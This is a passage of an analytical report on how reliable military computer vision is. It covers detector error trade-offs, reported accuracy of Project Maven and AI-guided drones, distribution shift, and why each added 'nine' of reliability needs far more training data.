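# The reliability of computer vision in defence

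## What do vision systems do in defence, and what is a nine of reliability?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Armed forces use it to find and identify objects in pictures from drones, satellites and the sensors on weapons. When the objects are of military interest, such as tanks or missile launchers, engineers call the software automatic target recognition. Most current systems learn from examples. Engineers give a program thousands of labelled pictures, and an algorithm derives the rules for recognising a launcher, so the engineers don't have to write them. These programs make mistakes, and how often they do so determines which jobs an armed force can give them. A system that picks out trucks for an analyst to look at can be wrong fairly often and still save work, but one that steers a missile or lands an aircraft cannot be wrong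 that often.

### From image to box

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. An object detector, now a neural network, takes in this grid, passes the numbers through many layers of weighted sums, and outputs a list of labelled boxes. To train the network, people draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and name each object. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the network's boxes and names come close to the human ones.

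An analyst sees only part of a detector's raw output. According to Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, most detectors produce many candidate boxes for every image, whatever the image contains. Each box has four coordinates, scores spread over the classes the model knows (say truck 0.7, launcher 0.2, bus 0.1) and a confidence between 0 and 1. A step called non-maximum suppression deletes boxes that largely duplicate a better one. The software then drops every box whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and displays the rest.

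People choose that threshold, and their choice trades one kind of error for another. With a low threshold, the system reports doubtful objects, so it has a low miss rate (the share of real targets it fails to report) but raises many false alarms, which are reports of an object that is absent or is something else. A high threshold has the opposite effect. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) measured this trade-off for two publicly available detectors. The task is civilian, but the models are a common general-purpose type. When thresholds were set to miss about 5% of the fire and smoke images, the detectors raised an alarm on 1.2% to 3.0% of the harmless images, depending on the model and the rule for combining boxes. Cutting misses to 1% raised false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9%, roughly four to twelve times as many. For some of the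 missed images, the detector produced no box even at a confidence of 0.001, so no threshold could have prevented those misses.

Confidence scores are easy to misread, because a box marked 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten. At the same confidence threshold of 0.5, one of Sandireddy's detectors missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. A user could not have known these miss rates without labelled images to check against.

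### What an error costs

Sorting surveillance video is the military job that best tolerates errors. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Without a detector, often nobody would look at the images, so anything it misses would probably have gone unseen anyway. A false alarm takes up a few seconds of an analyst's time.

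When the same boxes are used to build a list of targets, a mislabelled vehicle can get its occupants killed unless a person catches the mistake, and the intended pace leaves little time to do so. MeriTalk reported that US Army leaders want units to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If one in a hundred were wrong, a unit would make ten mistakes an hour.

Some weapons also use vision to guide themselves onto the target in the terminal phase, which Litnarovych (2026) gives as the last several hundred metres before impact. If jamming has cut the radio link by then, no operator can correct a lock on the wrong object, which wastes the weapon at best and at worst sends it into a bystander's car. The practice is already common. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months of 2026, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, a defence source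 told Janes (2026). Even an imperfect system can be a large improvement, because the alternative is poor. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a think tank's estimate that AI raises the odds of a Ukrainian drone hitting its target three- or four-fold.

In drone defence, a camera can help determine whether a speck in the sky is an attacking drone, a bird or a friendly aircraft. The defender has seconds to decide. A miss lets the attacker through, and a false alarm may lead the defender to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

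Navigation by camera differs from all of these because the aircraft depends on it continuously. Euromaidan Press (2026), citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, describes drones that find their position when satellite navigation fails by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. A bad match over open country may only send a cheap drone off course, but the same kind of mistake in the last moments of a landing can destroy an aircraft and kill its crew.

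Project Maven, the best-known military vision programme, sorts video and nominates targets. The Pentagon launched it in 2017, ostensibly to sort drone footage, but its founders always meant to use it for targeting too, as Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. "Maven" is now the name of the wider programme, which includes the automatic target recognition models. The programme also produced Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir developed and the government owns, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The platform collects drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other feeds, displays the models' detections as yellow boxes, and lets users check the labels, compare the available weapons and order a strike. A wrong box therefore starts in a recognition model, and a person sees it and may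 act on it in the Smart System. Project Maven became a programme of record (a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget) in 2023, by Palantir's account in DefenseScoop (2026), but a Pentagon memo ordered that status for the Smart System only in March 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the platform had over 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, though these figures don't measure how often the labels are right.

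### Counting in nines

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what its users need, under stated conditions, over a stated time or number of uses. Engineers often count it in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In general, the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so 95% is about 1.3 nines. Each added nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, so going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of every ten failures, even though the success rate rises by less than one percentage point.

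A percentage also needs a unit, which the word "accuracy" does not supply. Researchers usually score detectors by counting boxes. *TargetFinder* (2026), a paper on finding buttons in pictures of computer screens, gives the standard definitions. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover, and a common pass mark is 0.5. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds, or one minus the miss rate. Average precision, the usual headline number, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes, so it does not measure performance at the particular threshold a user would choose.

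A detector's score depends on whether it is measured by box or by image. Sandireddy's two detectors had average precisions of about 0.75 and 0.77, but at a threshold of 0.25 they flagged 95.7% and 97.7% of the images that contained fire or smoke. A slightly misplaced box lowers average precision, but the image still counts as detected. Both detectors did worse on images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. With the threshold set for 95% detection overall, they caught fewer than 92% of these images.

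Detection rates measured per frame of video are also ambiguous. A truck that stays in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 nearly identical frames. A detector that finds trucks in half of all frames may find every truck half the time, or it may find half of the trucks all the time and miss the others entirely. These are very different systems for a commander. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a reconnaissance robot, proposes counting each encounter with an object once, however many frames it fills.

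A soldier is more likely to count missions. RBC-Ukraine reported that all of the first ten test launches of a guidance module for small attack drones hit their targets. When another unit used the module in combat, one pilot estimated that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Both samples are tiny, and the combat figure counts whole strikes, so any fault between launch and impact could lower it, including faults unrelated to vision.

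### Chains and rare targets

A 99% success rate can be much less reassuring than it sounds, because a mission may depend on several steps. Suppose that a strike system must detect a vehicle, identify it, track it and steer to it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all four succeed 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of the time, so the mission fails about four times as often as any one step. Without independence, the mission success rate would still lie between 96%, if no two failures occurred on the same mission, and 99%, if all four steps always failed together, for example because of fog. For the whole chain to reach 99% with independent failures, each step would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

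The other calculation concerns rare targets. Suppose a detector searches 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. It detects 99% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. On average it will report 9.9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Its precision is therefore about 9%, meaning that about ten of every eleven reports are wrong. Even if it detected every launcher, its precision would still be about 9%, because the false alarms come from the 9,990 other vehicles. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never reported a launcher would be right about 99.9% of the vehicles, one nine more than the detector's 99%.

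More nines change both results, if every step in the chain gains them and the detector gains them against misses and false alarms alike:

| Nines | Success rate | Failures in 10,000 uses | Four independent steps | Precision in the launcher search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 1,000 | 65.6% | 0.9% |
| Two | 99% | 100 | 96.1% | 9.0% |
| Three | 99.9% | 10 | 99.6% | 50.0% |
| Four | 99.99% | 1 | 99.96% | 90.9% |

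Even at three nines, half of the reported launchers would be something else.

A real search had a similar result. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained a detector that found 99.0% of missile sites in validation and correctly rejected 99.75% of the other image patches. They ran it on 19.7 million overlapping patches covering about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, an area with 16 known sites. At the validation error rate, it would have produced about 49,000 false detections. A strict threshold of 0.9 left 2,079 detections, and grouping neighbouring ones reduced these to 354 candidates. The candidates included all 16 known sites and 338 places that were not missile sites, a precision of 4.5%.

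Whether 4.5% is bad depends on how the list of candidates is used. In an earlier study of the same area, people needed about 42 minutes to review some 2,100 candidates, far less time than searching the imagery by eye. A list that is mostly wrong can therefore be very useful to an analyst, but a weapon that attacked everything on it would hit 21 wrong places for every missile site.

### The standard in civil aviation

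Civil aircraft regulators set limits in failures per flight hour, and their numbers are far smaller. The US Federal Aviation Administration sorts the possible failures of a large aircraft's systems by severity, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each class with a probability. A minor failure, such as one that slightly adds to the crew's workload, should happen no more than about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a major failure and once in 10 million for a hazardous one, which may kill a small number of people. Each catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft, must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so rarely that nobody expects it during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type.

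These rates do not translate directly into the percentages that vision researchers report, because the units differ. A detector using a camera that runs at 30 frames a second can make 108,000 errors in an hour. If any single bad frame could bring the aircraft down, and if errors were independent, the one-in-a-billion target would allow about one bad frame in a hundred trillion, or 14 nines per frame. The missile-site detector had between two and three nines per patch. It would not be sensible to try to close that gap with the detector alone, and the FAA does not allow a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe. An aircraft that lands by camera therefore needs another way to catch a bad frame before it does harm.

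Some military guidance gives no figure for the required reliability. *Measuring Reliability*, a discussion card made with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says the required level depends on the mission and the consequences of failure. It also says that an AI system that replaces people or an older system must be at least as reliable as they were.

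## How accurate have military vision systems been in use?

To check that an AI system is at least as reliable as the people it replaces, an armed force needs reliability figures for both. Defence ministries rarely publish either. Most of what the public knows about Project Maven's accuracy comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who interviewed people who built and used it. For attack drones, the evidence is mainly combat footage and statements by soldiers and manufacturers. Academic researchers have measured other systems more carefully, and their results help explain why the military figures vary so much.

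### Radar images from the 1990s

Engineers worked on automatic target recognition long before today's neural networks. In the mid-1990s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force ran the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. An aircraft imaged parked military vehicles with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and can therefore work at night and through cloud. The Air Force later released small images of ten kinds of vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier. Researchers still test recognition programs on these images, partly because few other radar images of military vehicles are public.

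In the usual test, a program learns from images that the radar took while looking down at 17 degrees, then has to name the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees, with very little else changed. Researchers call these standard operating conditions. Under extended operating conditions, they make a larger change, such as to the viewing angle or the equipment fitted to the vehicle. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, trained a network that named 99.13% of the vehicles correctly under standard conditions. When they tested at 30 degrees, with only four kinds of vehicle to tell apart, it got 96.12% right. The error rate rose more than fourfold, from 0.87% to 3.88%.

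Even the score under standard conditions may overstate the software's accuracy. In MSTAR, the ground around the vehicles differs by vehicle type, so a network can get some answers right by recognising the ground. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much each region of an image contributed to a network's answer and found that networks did use the ground in this way. The usual test cannot detect this because the test images show the same ground as the training images.

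MSTAR is also easy because each image is already cropped around a single vehicle, which in the usual test always belongs to one of the known types. The program never has to search a landscape for vehicles or reject an unfamiliar one, such as a farm lorry. In 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues released *ATRNet-STAR*, a larger collection of over 190,000 radar images showing 40 kinds of vehicle in varied surroundings. Researchers can use it to train a program in one kind of scene and test it in another.

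### Maven's first years

Project Maven's software had the harder job of finding people and vehicles in live drone video. The team fielded its first product in December 2017. A week after combat trials began, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One.

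Users gave Manson a much less flattering account. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of her book on Maven, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson explained one reason to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software judged each video frame separately and found an object in some frames but not in others, so its marks flickered and distracted viewers. If a detector finds a truck in 80% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box will be missing from about six frames every second. The software also marked far too many things.

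The Maven team then sent somebody who understood drone video to work beside the operators and adjust how they used the software. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The operators began to find the software somewhat useful. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus writes, more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong.

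Both figures could be right if the 80% figure measured recall and the other reflected precision. A detector that finds 80 of 100 objects and raises 90 false alarms has a recall of 80%, but 90 of its 170 reports are wrong. To compare the two claims, an outsider would need to know how the team counted errors and over how much video. The case of the man in the bushes shows that the software could find something people had missed, but calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the people the software failed to find.

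*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm, although better detection would in principle let a force avoid hitting the wrong people.

By 2020 the Maven team was also training models on satellite photographs. Late that year the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held its first Scarlet Dragon exercise. Soldiers and marines used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to identify an inflatable tank, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET, and the system then passed the data to a Marine missile system. The exercise was a useful trial of the link between satellite and launcher, but it was about as easy as a recognition test could be, since the tank stood in the open on an American army base.

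### The Philippines and Ukraine

The early training video came largely from drones over the Middle East, because US forces were fighting there. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms were often very poor even in that region. Once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, US forces tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower.

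Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the conditions again. Manson puts detection scores in this period at 10 to 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, and they had trouble with tanks. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for battle damage assessment (checking whether a strike has succeeded). Such errors can lead forces to fire a second missile at a wreck or leave a working tank alone.

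An official has confirmed one part of this account on the record. In May 2023 Albon reported remarks by Mark Munsell, then director of data and innovation at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over much of Maven. Munsell said the agency had not typically trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment, but had begun to do so because of Ukraine.

US forces began trying to fix the problem within weeks of the invasion. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that they gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain their algorithms, sometimes overnight. Manson told The Wire China that the scores "started to come back up", but she did not say how far. Pictures of a column on a road show many tanks in much the same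 setting, so a model trained on them could get much better at finding tanks on roads in late winter but improve far less on tanks parked under trees.

By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", locations they might choose to strike. Kraus reports 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. That output suggests the officers found the system worth using, but it doesn't show how many detections they discarded or how many tanks the software missed.

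These theatre figures are individually weak evidence because they come from a journalist's interviews, and she gives no sample sizes or definition of accuracy. The direction of change is better supported, since it fits both Munsell's remarks and soldiers' experience in a separate study. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and others who had developed Maven Smart System. Soldiers told her team that an algorithm still worked but performed less well as the weather shifted. The soldiers went back to the developers to improve it across different weather conditions.

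### Sixty per cent against 84%

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Maven compare it with soldiers and come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, Bloomberg, February 2024). According to the summary in *NYT* (York, 2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven is closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Both are below 90%, or "one nine", and the software's error rate of about 40% is two and a half times the soldiers' 16%.

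This is incomplete as a scientific comparison. A careful test would show the soldiers and the algorithms the same images, give each a stated time to answer, and report the number of images. It would also test the soldiers on snowy scenes, since people also struggle to identify white vehicles on white ground. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% is therefore best read as the result of one comparison with one group of analysts.

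Members of the team also objected that software and analysts do different work, because an algorithm can search more territory than any group of people and then pass on what it finds for a person to check. Suppose a region's tanks are spread evenly and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the imagery. If they identify 84% of the tanks in that tenth, they find 8.4% of the region's tanks, whereas software that identifies 60% everywhere finds 60%. The objection is fair for a search, provided that false alarms don't use up the analysts' time. It is much weaker when the force has a particular vehicle in view and wants to know what it is, because then only the quality of the identification matters.

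A single figure for Maven's accuracy is also slightly misleading. Probasco counts at least 21 companies that helped develop the Smart System, and the 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles in which developers changed the software and soldiers tried it. At that pace, about ten cycles would have passed between February 2024 and autumn 2026, so the current models may be much more accurate than 60%. They may also be excellent at recognising some objects and poor at others, which an average would hide.

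Outsiders cannot tell how accurate Maven is, because no current official accuracy figures are public. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Probasco left the details of the system out of her study because the military was still using it. In May 2023, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven had made "important strides" in detecting targets, but Albon's report of his remarks included no figures for them. Some of this secrecy has a military reason, since an enemy who knew that a model failed in snow could plan around it. The secrecy also means there is no published evidence that Maven's models have improved as quickly as its use has grown.

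### Ships in the Pacific

In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to recognise them. It planned to put these algorithms on drones that could find a ship without a radio link, because it expected China to jam the links in a war over Taiwan. In the summer of 2025 officials showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a video in which an algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer.

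Manson's accounts of that success differ. She told The Wire China that the algorithms had become so good that officials demonstrated them to Caine. She told Bateman that they could "sometimes" recognise the destroyer, and that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. Both may be true, since whoever prepares a demonstration can choose a clip in which the software works. She also told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data.

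Part of the difficulty was that the engineers were moving the software to a different sensor. The Maven team had built algorithms to detect objects such as tanks in satellite images. From above, a ship appears as a long outline with a recognisable deck, but a camera on a small drone boat films it from the side and close to the water, often with waves hiding part of it. Some of these boats have only one camera, and a little spray on the lens could make the algorithm lose the vessel it was tracking. Manson points out that a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable.

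By Manson's account, the algorithms also arrived late and were hard to fit to many different kinds of drone. Some drone makers declined them because they had their own vision software, although her understanding is that these companies had trained it on far less data. A buyer would therefore need to test each maker's drone separately, since a result for the Maven algorithm does not show how well a boat running different software would perform.

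### Drones that steer by camera

Most of the vision software on attack drones in Ukraine has had a narrower task than Maven's. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a human operator finds and selects the target, the drone stores an image of it, and the software uses that image to keep the drone pointed at the target even if the target moves or the radio link fails. The software does not necessarily have to recognise what kind of object the target is.

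A simple tracker of this kind saves the patch of pixels that the operator selected. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the best match and steers towards it. It then updates the saved patch, because the target looks larger as the drone gets closer. But if smoke briefly covers the vehicle, or the patch includes some of the ground beside it, the next saved patch contains a little less of the vehicle. After several such updates, the drone can end up following part of the background.

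A vision error may have caused a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, to miss its target. The Institute for the Study of War cites combat footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The video does not show the cause, and a mechanical fault could produce the same swerve. Other reports described glitches in the drone's automatic lock around the same time. Footage also showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. Such clips cannot be used to calculate a hit rate, because armies and their supporters choose which ones to publish.

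Ukrainian manufacturers have been fairly frank about the technology's weaknesses. In 2024, one chief executive blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. In May 2025, another manufacturer, who had been testing drones with terminal guidance for almost two years, said the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. In his experience, it usually worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances. He said small drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. These remarks are more credible than advertising because a manufacturer has little to gain from criticising his own kind of product.

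Pilots of these drones like a wide view, which makes distant targets small in the image. At 500 metres, a camera that covers 90 degrees takes in a strip about 1,000 metres wide. If the image is 640 pixels across, a tank seven metres long fills between four and five of them, which leaves almost nothing to distinguish it from a van. At 100 metres the same tank fills about 22 pixels. A narrower lens or a sharper sensor would help, but would add weight, raise the price or reduce the pilot's field of view.

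Fixed targets are much easier. York reports that an unnamed source told CNN in April 2024 that Ukraine's long-range drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data and could strike with a precision of metres. The source had an interest in the programme, but the claim isn't implausible. A refinery, for example, is large and doesn't move, and the attacker can prepare weeks ahead.

The Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. Both had turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them, which electronic jamming cannot cut off. The choice suggests that units found these drones more reliable than AI-guided ones. At the same time, a Ukrainian start-up announced autonomous missions by a "mothership" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres, but the institute judged that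 the effectiveness of the motherships was still unclear. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that selects its own targets.

That assessment is out of date on scale, as Ukraine's heavy use of Hornet munitions in 2026 shows. Public evidence on hit rates has hardly improved and still consists of items such as one pilot's estimate for 20 combat launches of a guidance module. The think-tank estimate that AI multiplies a drone's odds of hitting is encouraging, but it compares AI-guided drones with drones that often lose their radio link before they arrive. Much of the gain could come from surviving jamming, and a tracker that occasionally followed the wrong object would still show a large improvement. An army could separate jamming resistance from tracking accuracy by launching similar drones at similar targets with the guidance on and off and counting every launch,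 including drones that vanish, but neither army has published such a count.

### Why accuracy collapses

A pilot who has learned to recognise tanks in the desert can still recognise them in the Philippines. The software largely could not, because training only reduces the network's errors on the training images and doesn't separate the tank's pixels from the background. The labelled boxes contain sand and shadow as well as vehicles, and the network also processes the area around the boxes. It can learn to use any feature that helps to predict the label.

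Suppose that in desert video, tracks in the sand reveal a vehicle 95% of the time, while its outline is clear enough to reveal it only 80% of the time. A network trained on this video will learn to rely more on the tracks. It will score very well on more desert video, so an engineer who looks only at the score will see no problem. In the jungle, where there are no tracks in the sand, the network will have to detect vehicles by their outline, which it did not have to rely on in training.

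Statisticians describe this with two probability distributions of images and labels: P for those in training and Q for those in use. The difference between P and Q is called distribution shift. Training makes the average error over P small, and a test on fresh images from P can confirm it. The average error over Q can still be large unless Q resembles P in the respects that matter to the network. In MSTAR, the ordinary test images come from nearly the same distribution as the training images, so a score of 99% on them is little evidence of how accurate a network would be on another battlefield.

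Several kinds of shift affected Maven at once. In the Philippines, the background changed from yellow to green, and the objects changed too. Snow hid tracks, softened outlines and turned the ground white. A target whose turret had been blown off lacked one of its most distinctive parts when seen from above. Spray on a lens altered the sensor's image of a ship, though the ship itself had not changed.

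The confidence threshold can make the fall in performance look more sudden than it is. If the network's scores for real tanks drop from about 0.7 to 0.4, a display with a threshold of 0.5 will go from showing most tanks to showing very few. It is worse if the network gives high scores to wrong identifications in new surroundings, because nothing on the screen then warns the user.

### Measuring the shift

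Researchers outside the military have measured this effect by altering images without changing the objects in them. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the test pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and digitally added 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, blur and electronic noise, at five strengths each. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, correctly named about 76% of the clean pictures and an average of about 39% of the damaged ones. This resembles Maven's drop in accuracy in snow, although drawing flakes over a photograph is different from photographing a tank with snow on it.

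Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied changes that had occurred naturally, without any attempt at concealment. In one test from their *WILDS* collection, a network sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. The researchers trained it on images taken before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. It scored about 60% on unseen images from the earlier years and 53% on the later ones. In Africa, where it did worst, the later score was only 32%. No region had scored much below 58% in the earlier years, so a test using only images from that period would not have revealed the problem.

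Both studies used networks that are now old. Engineers have since moved to large pretrained models, which learn from hundreds of millions of pictures before being trained for a particular job. A model trained on pictures of jungles, snow and deserts should depend less on the background in one set of training images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same satellite task in *Model soups*. They took several copies of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, trained them further and averaged their weights. On the later images, the overall score rose from 53% to about 70%, and the score for the worst region rose from 32% to about 48%.

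That is a large improvement in every region, and much of it came from pretraining. But the gap between the average score and the worst region's score was about 21 percentage points before and about 22 afterwards. A commander with forces in the worst region would have a better model than before, but would still greatly overestimate its performance there by relying on the average score.

More recently, *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested large models pretrained for satellite and aerial images on six tasks, using images with 12 kinds of artificial damage. The loss in performance ranged from less than 1% to more than 20%, depending on the model, the task and the damage, and tended to be smaller for models that had learned from text as well as images. Some combinations were therefore barely affected, unlike ResNet-50 on ImageNet's damaged images, but the two tests are too different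 to compare their numbers directly. Blurring or rotating a satellite image is also a milder change than moving from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

It is also uncertain how much pretraining helps with military targets. It helps most with things that are common in the pretraining images. The web has many photographs of snow and of tanks, though many of the tank photographs were taken from the ground in good light. It has far fewer military satellite images or thermal drone images of a snow-covered T-72 without its turret, and the armed forces that have such images keep most of them secret.

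## Why is each added nine harder to obtain than the last?

Going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only a tenth as many failures as going from 90% to 99%, and in most measurements each added nine takes many times more data than the last. More data does usually help. Retraining on fresh pictures, for example, brought Maven's scores back up after the invasion of Ukraine.

### What a nine costs in data

Researchers who train similar networks on larger and larger datasets usually find that the error follows a power law, E = cN^(−a), where N is the number of training examples, c is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and a sets how quickly the error falls. Adding a nine means cutting the error by a factor of ten, which requires 10^(1/a) times as many examples. That is 100 times as many if a is 0.5, and about 2,150 times as many if a is 0.3. Halving the error takes four times the data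 if a is 0.5, and about ten times if a is 0.3.

Suppose a detector reaches 90% after training on 10,000 labelled images:

| Success rate | Images needed if a = 0.5 | Images needed if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 million | 22 million |
| 99.9% | 100 million | 46 billion |
| 99.99% | 10 billion | 100 trillion |

The classic measurements come from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu trained image networks on between one and 800 photographs per ImageNet category. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the networks did little better than guess. Beyond that, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.309 if the network's first answer had to be right and 0.488 if the right answer could be anywhere in its top five. Each added nine,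 a tenfold cut in error, would therefore require about 1,700 times the data on the first measure and about 110 times on the second. A system that gives an analyst a shortlist of possible vehicles could gain nines with far less data than one that has to name the vehicle. Better network designs reduced the error but did not increase the exponents.

Those networks are old, and the best-known of them, ResNet-50, falls well short of one nine on ImageNet. That study did not track any network's improvement from two nines to three, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also warns that the exponents are not necessarily universal, and that the power-law form may partly reflect how researchers fit their curves.

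More recent vision studies still find shrinking returns. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to predict, from a view of the road, the path a human driver would take over the next three seconds (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They estimated that reducing the final position error by 1% from its level at 8,192 hours would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Adding a nine would require a 90% reduction, but on their fitted curve even unlimited driving of the same kind would reduce the error by only about 7%. These estimates may also be too optimistic, since a curve fitted to the smaller datasets implied that about 4,800 hours would give the accuracy that actually took 8,192.

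*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), another driving study, reports a similar pattern. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 2 million video segments reduced the model's path error by 14%, from 1.02 to 0.87 metres, but almost all of that improvement was reached by 500,000 segments. Quadrupling the data from there reduced the error by less than 1%. The developers kept the number of training steps fixed, so longer training might have improved the result for the largest dataset.

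The best evidence on scale for satellite images comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained on collections of between 5,000 and a million full satellite scenes and found an exponent of only 0.03, so ten times the data lowered the loss by about 7%. This result can't be used to calculate what another nine would require, because the loss measured how well the network reconstructed hidden parts of an image, not how often it missed a tank. The fit also rests on only three of six training runs because the other three got stuck. Still, the result suggests that adding more imagery alone helps little. Making the network bigger produced no measurable improvement under the same training budget.

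The amount of data needed also depends on whether the user counts errors per image patch or per item. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of an inspection model that is correct on 95% of image patches, when an item may have 30 patches. If errors are independent, the model makes at least one mistake on 78.5% of such items. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about one patch in 3,000, which, with a = 0.5, would take some 22,000 times the data.

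### The long tail

Each added nine is harder to obtain partly because most new data repeats the old. In NVIDIA's collection, the car was keeping its lane in 91.8% of the examples, turning in 5.2% and changing lanes in 3%. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) also notes that uninteresting cases such as driving straight dominate driving data. Another thousand hours of driving adds many more examples of straight road and perhaps one of an overturned lorry. Engineers call the many rare kinds of situation the long tail.

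A short calculation shows how a tail of rare situations can produce a power law. Suppose the types of situation are ranked from most to least common, and the type at rank k makes up a share ck^(−s) of all images, where s is greater than 1. Suppose also that the learner fails on each type until it has seen one example, and handles it correctly after that.

After N random images, the learner will probably have seen every type whose share is above 1/N and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary is at rank K, where cK^(−s) = 1/N, so K = (cN)^(1/s). The learner will still fail on the types beyond K, whose shares add up to roughly cK^(1−s)/(s−1). Substituting for K shows that this error shrinks in proportion to N^(−(s−1)/s), which is a power law with a = (s−1)/s.

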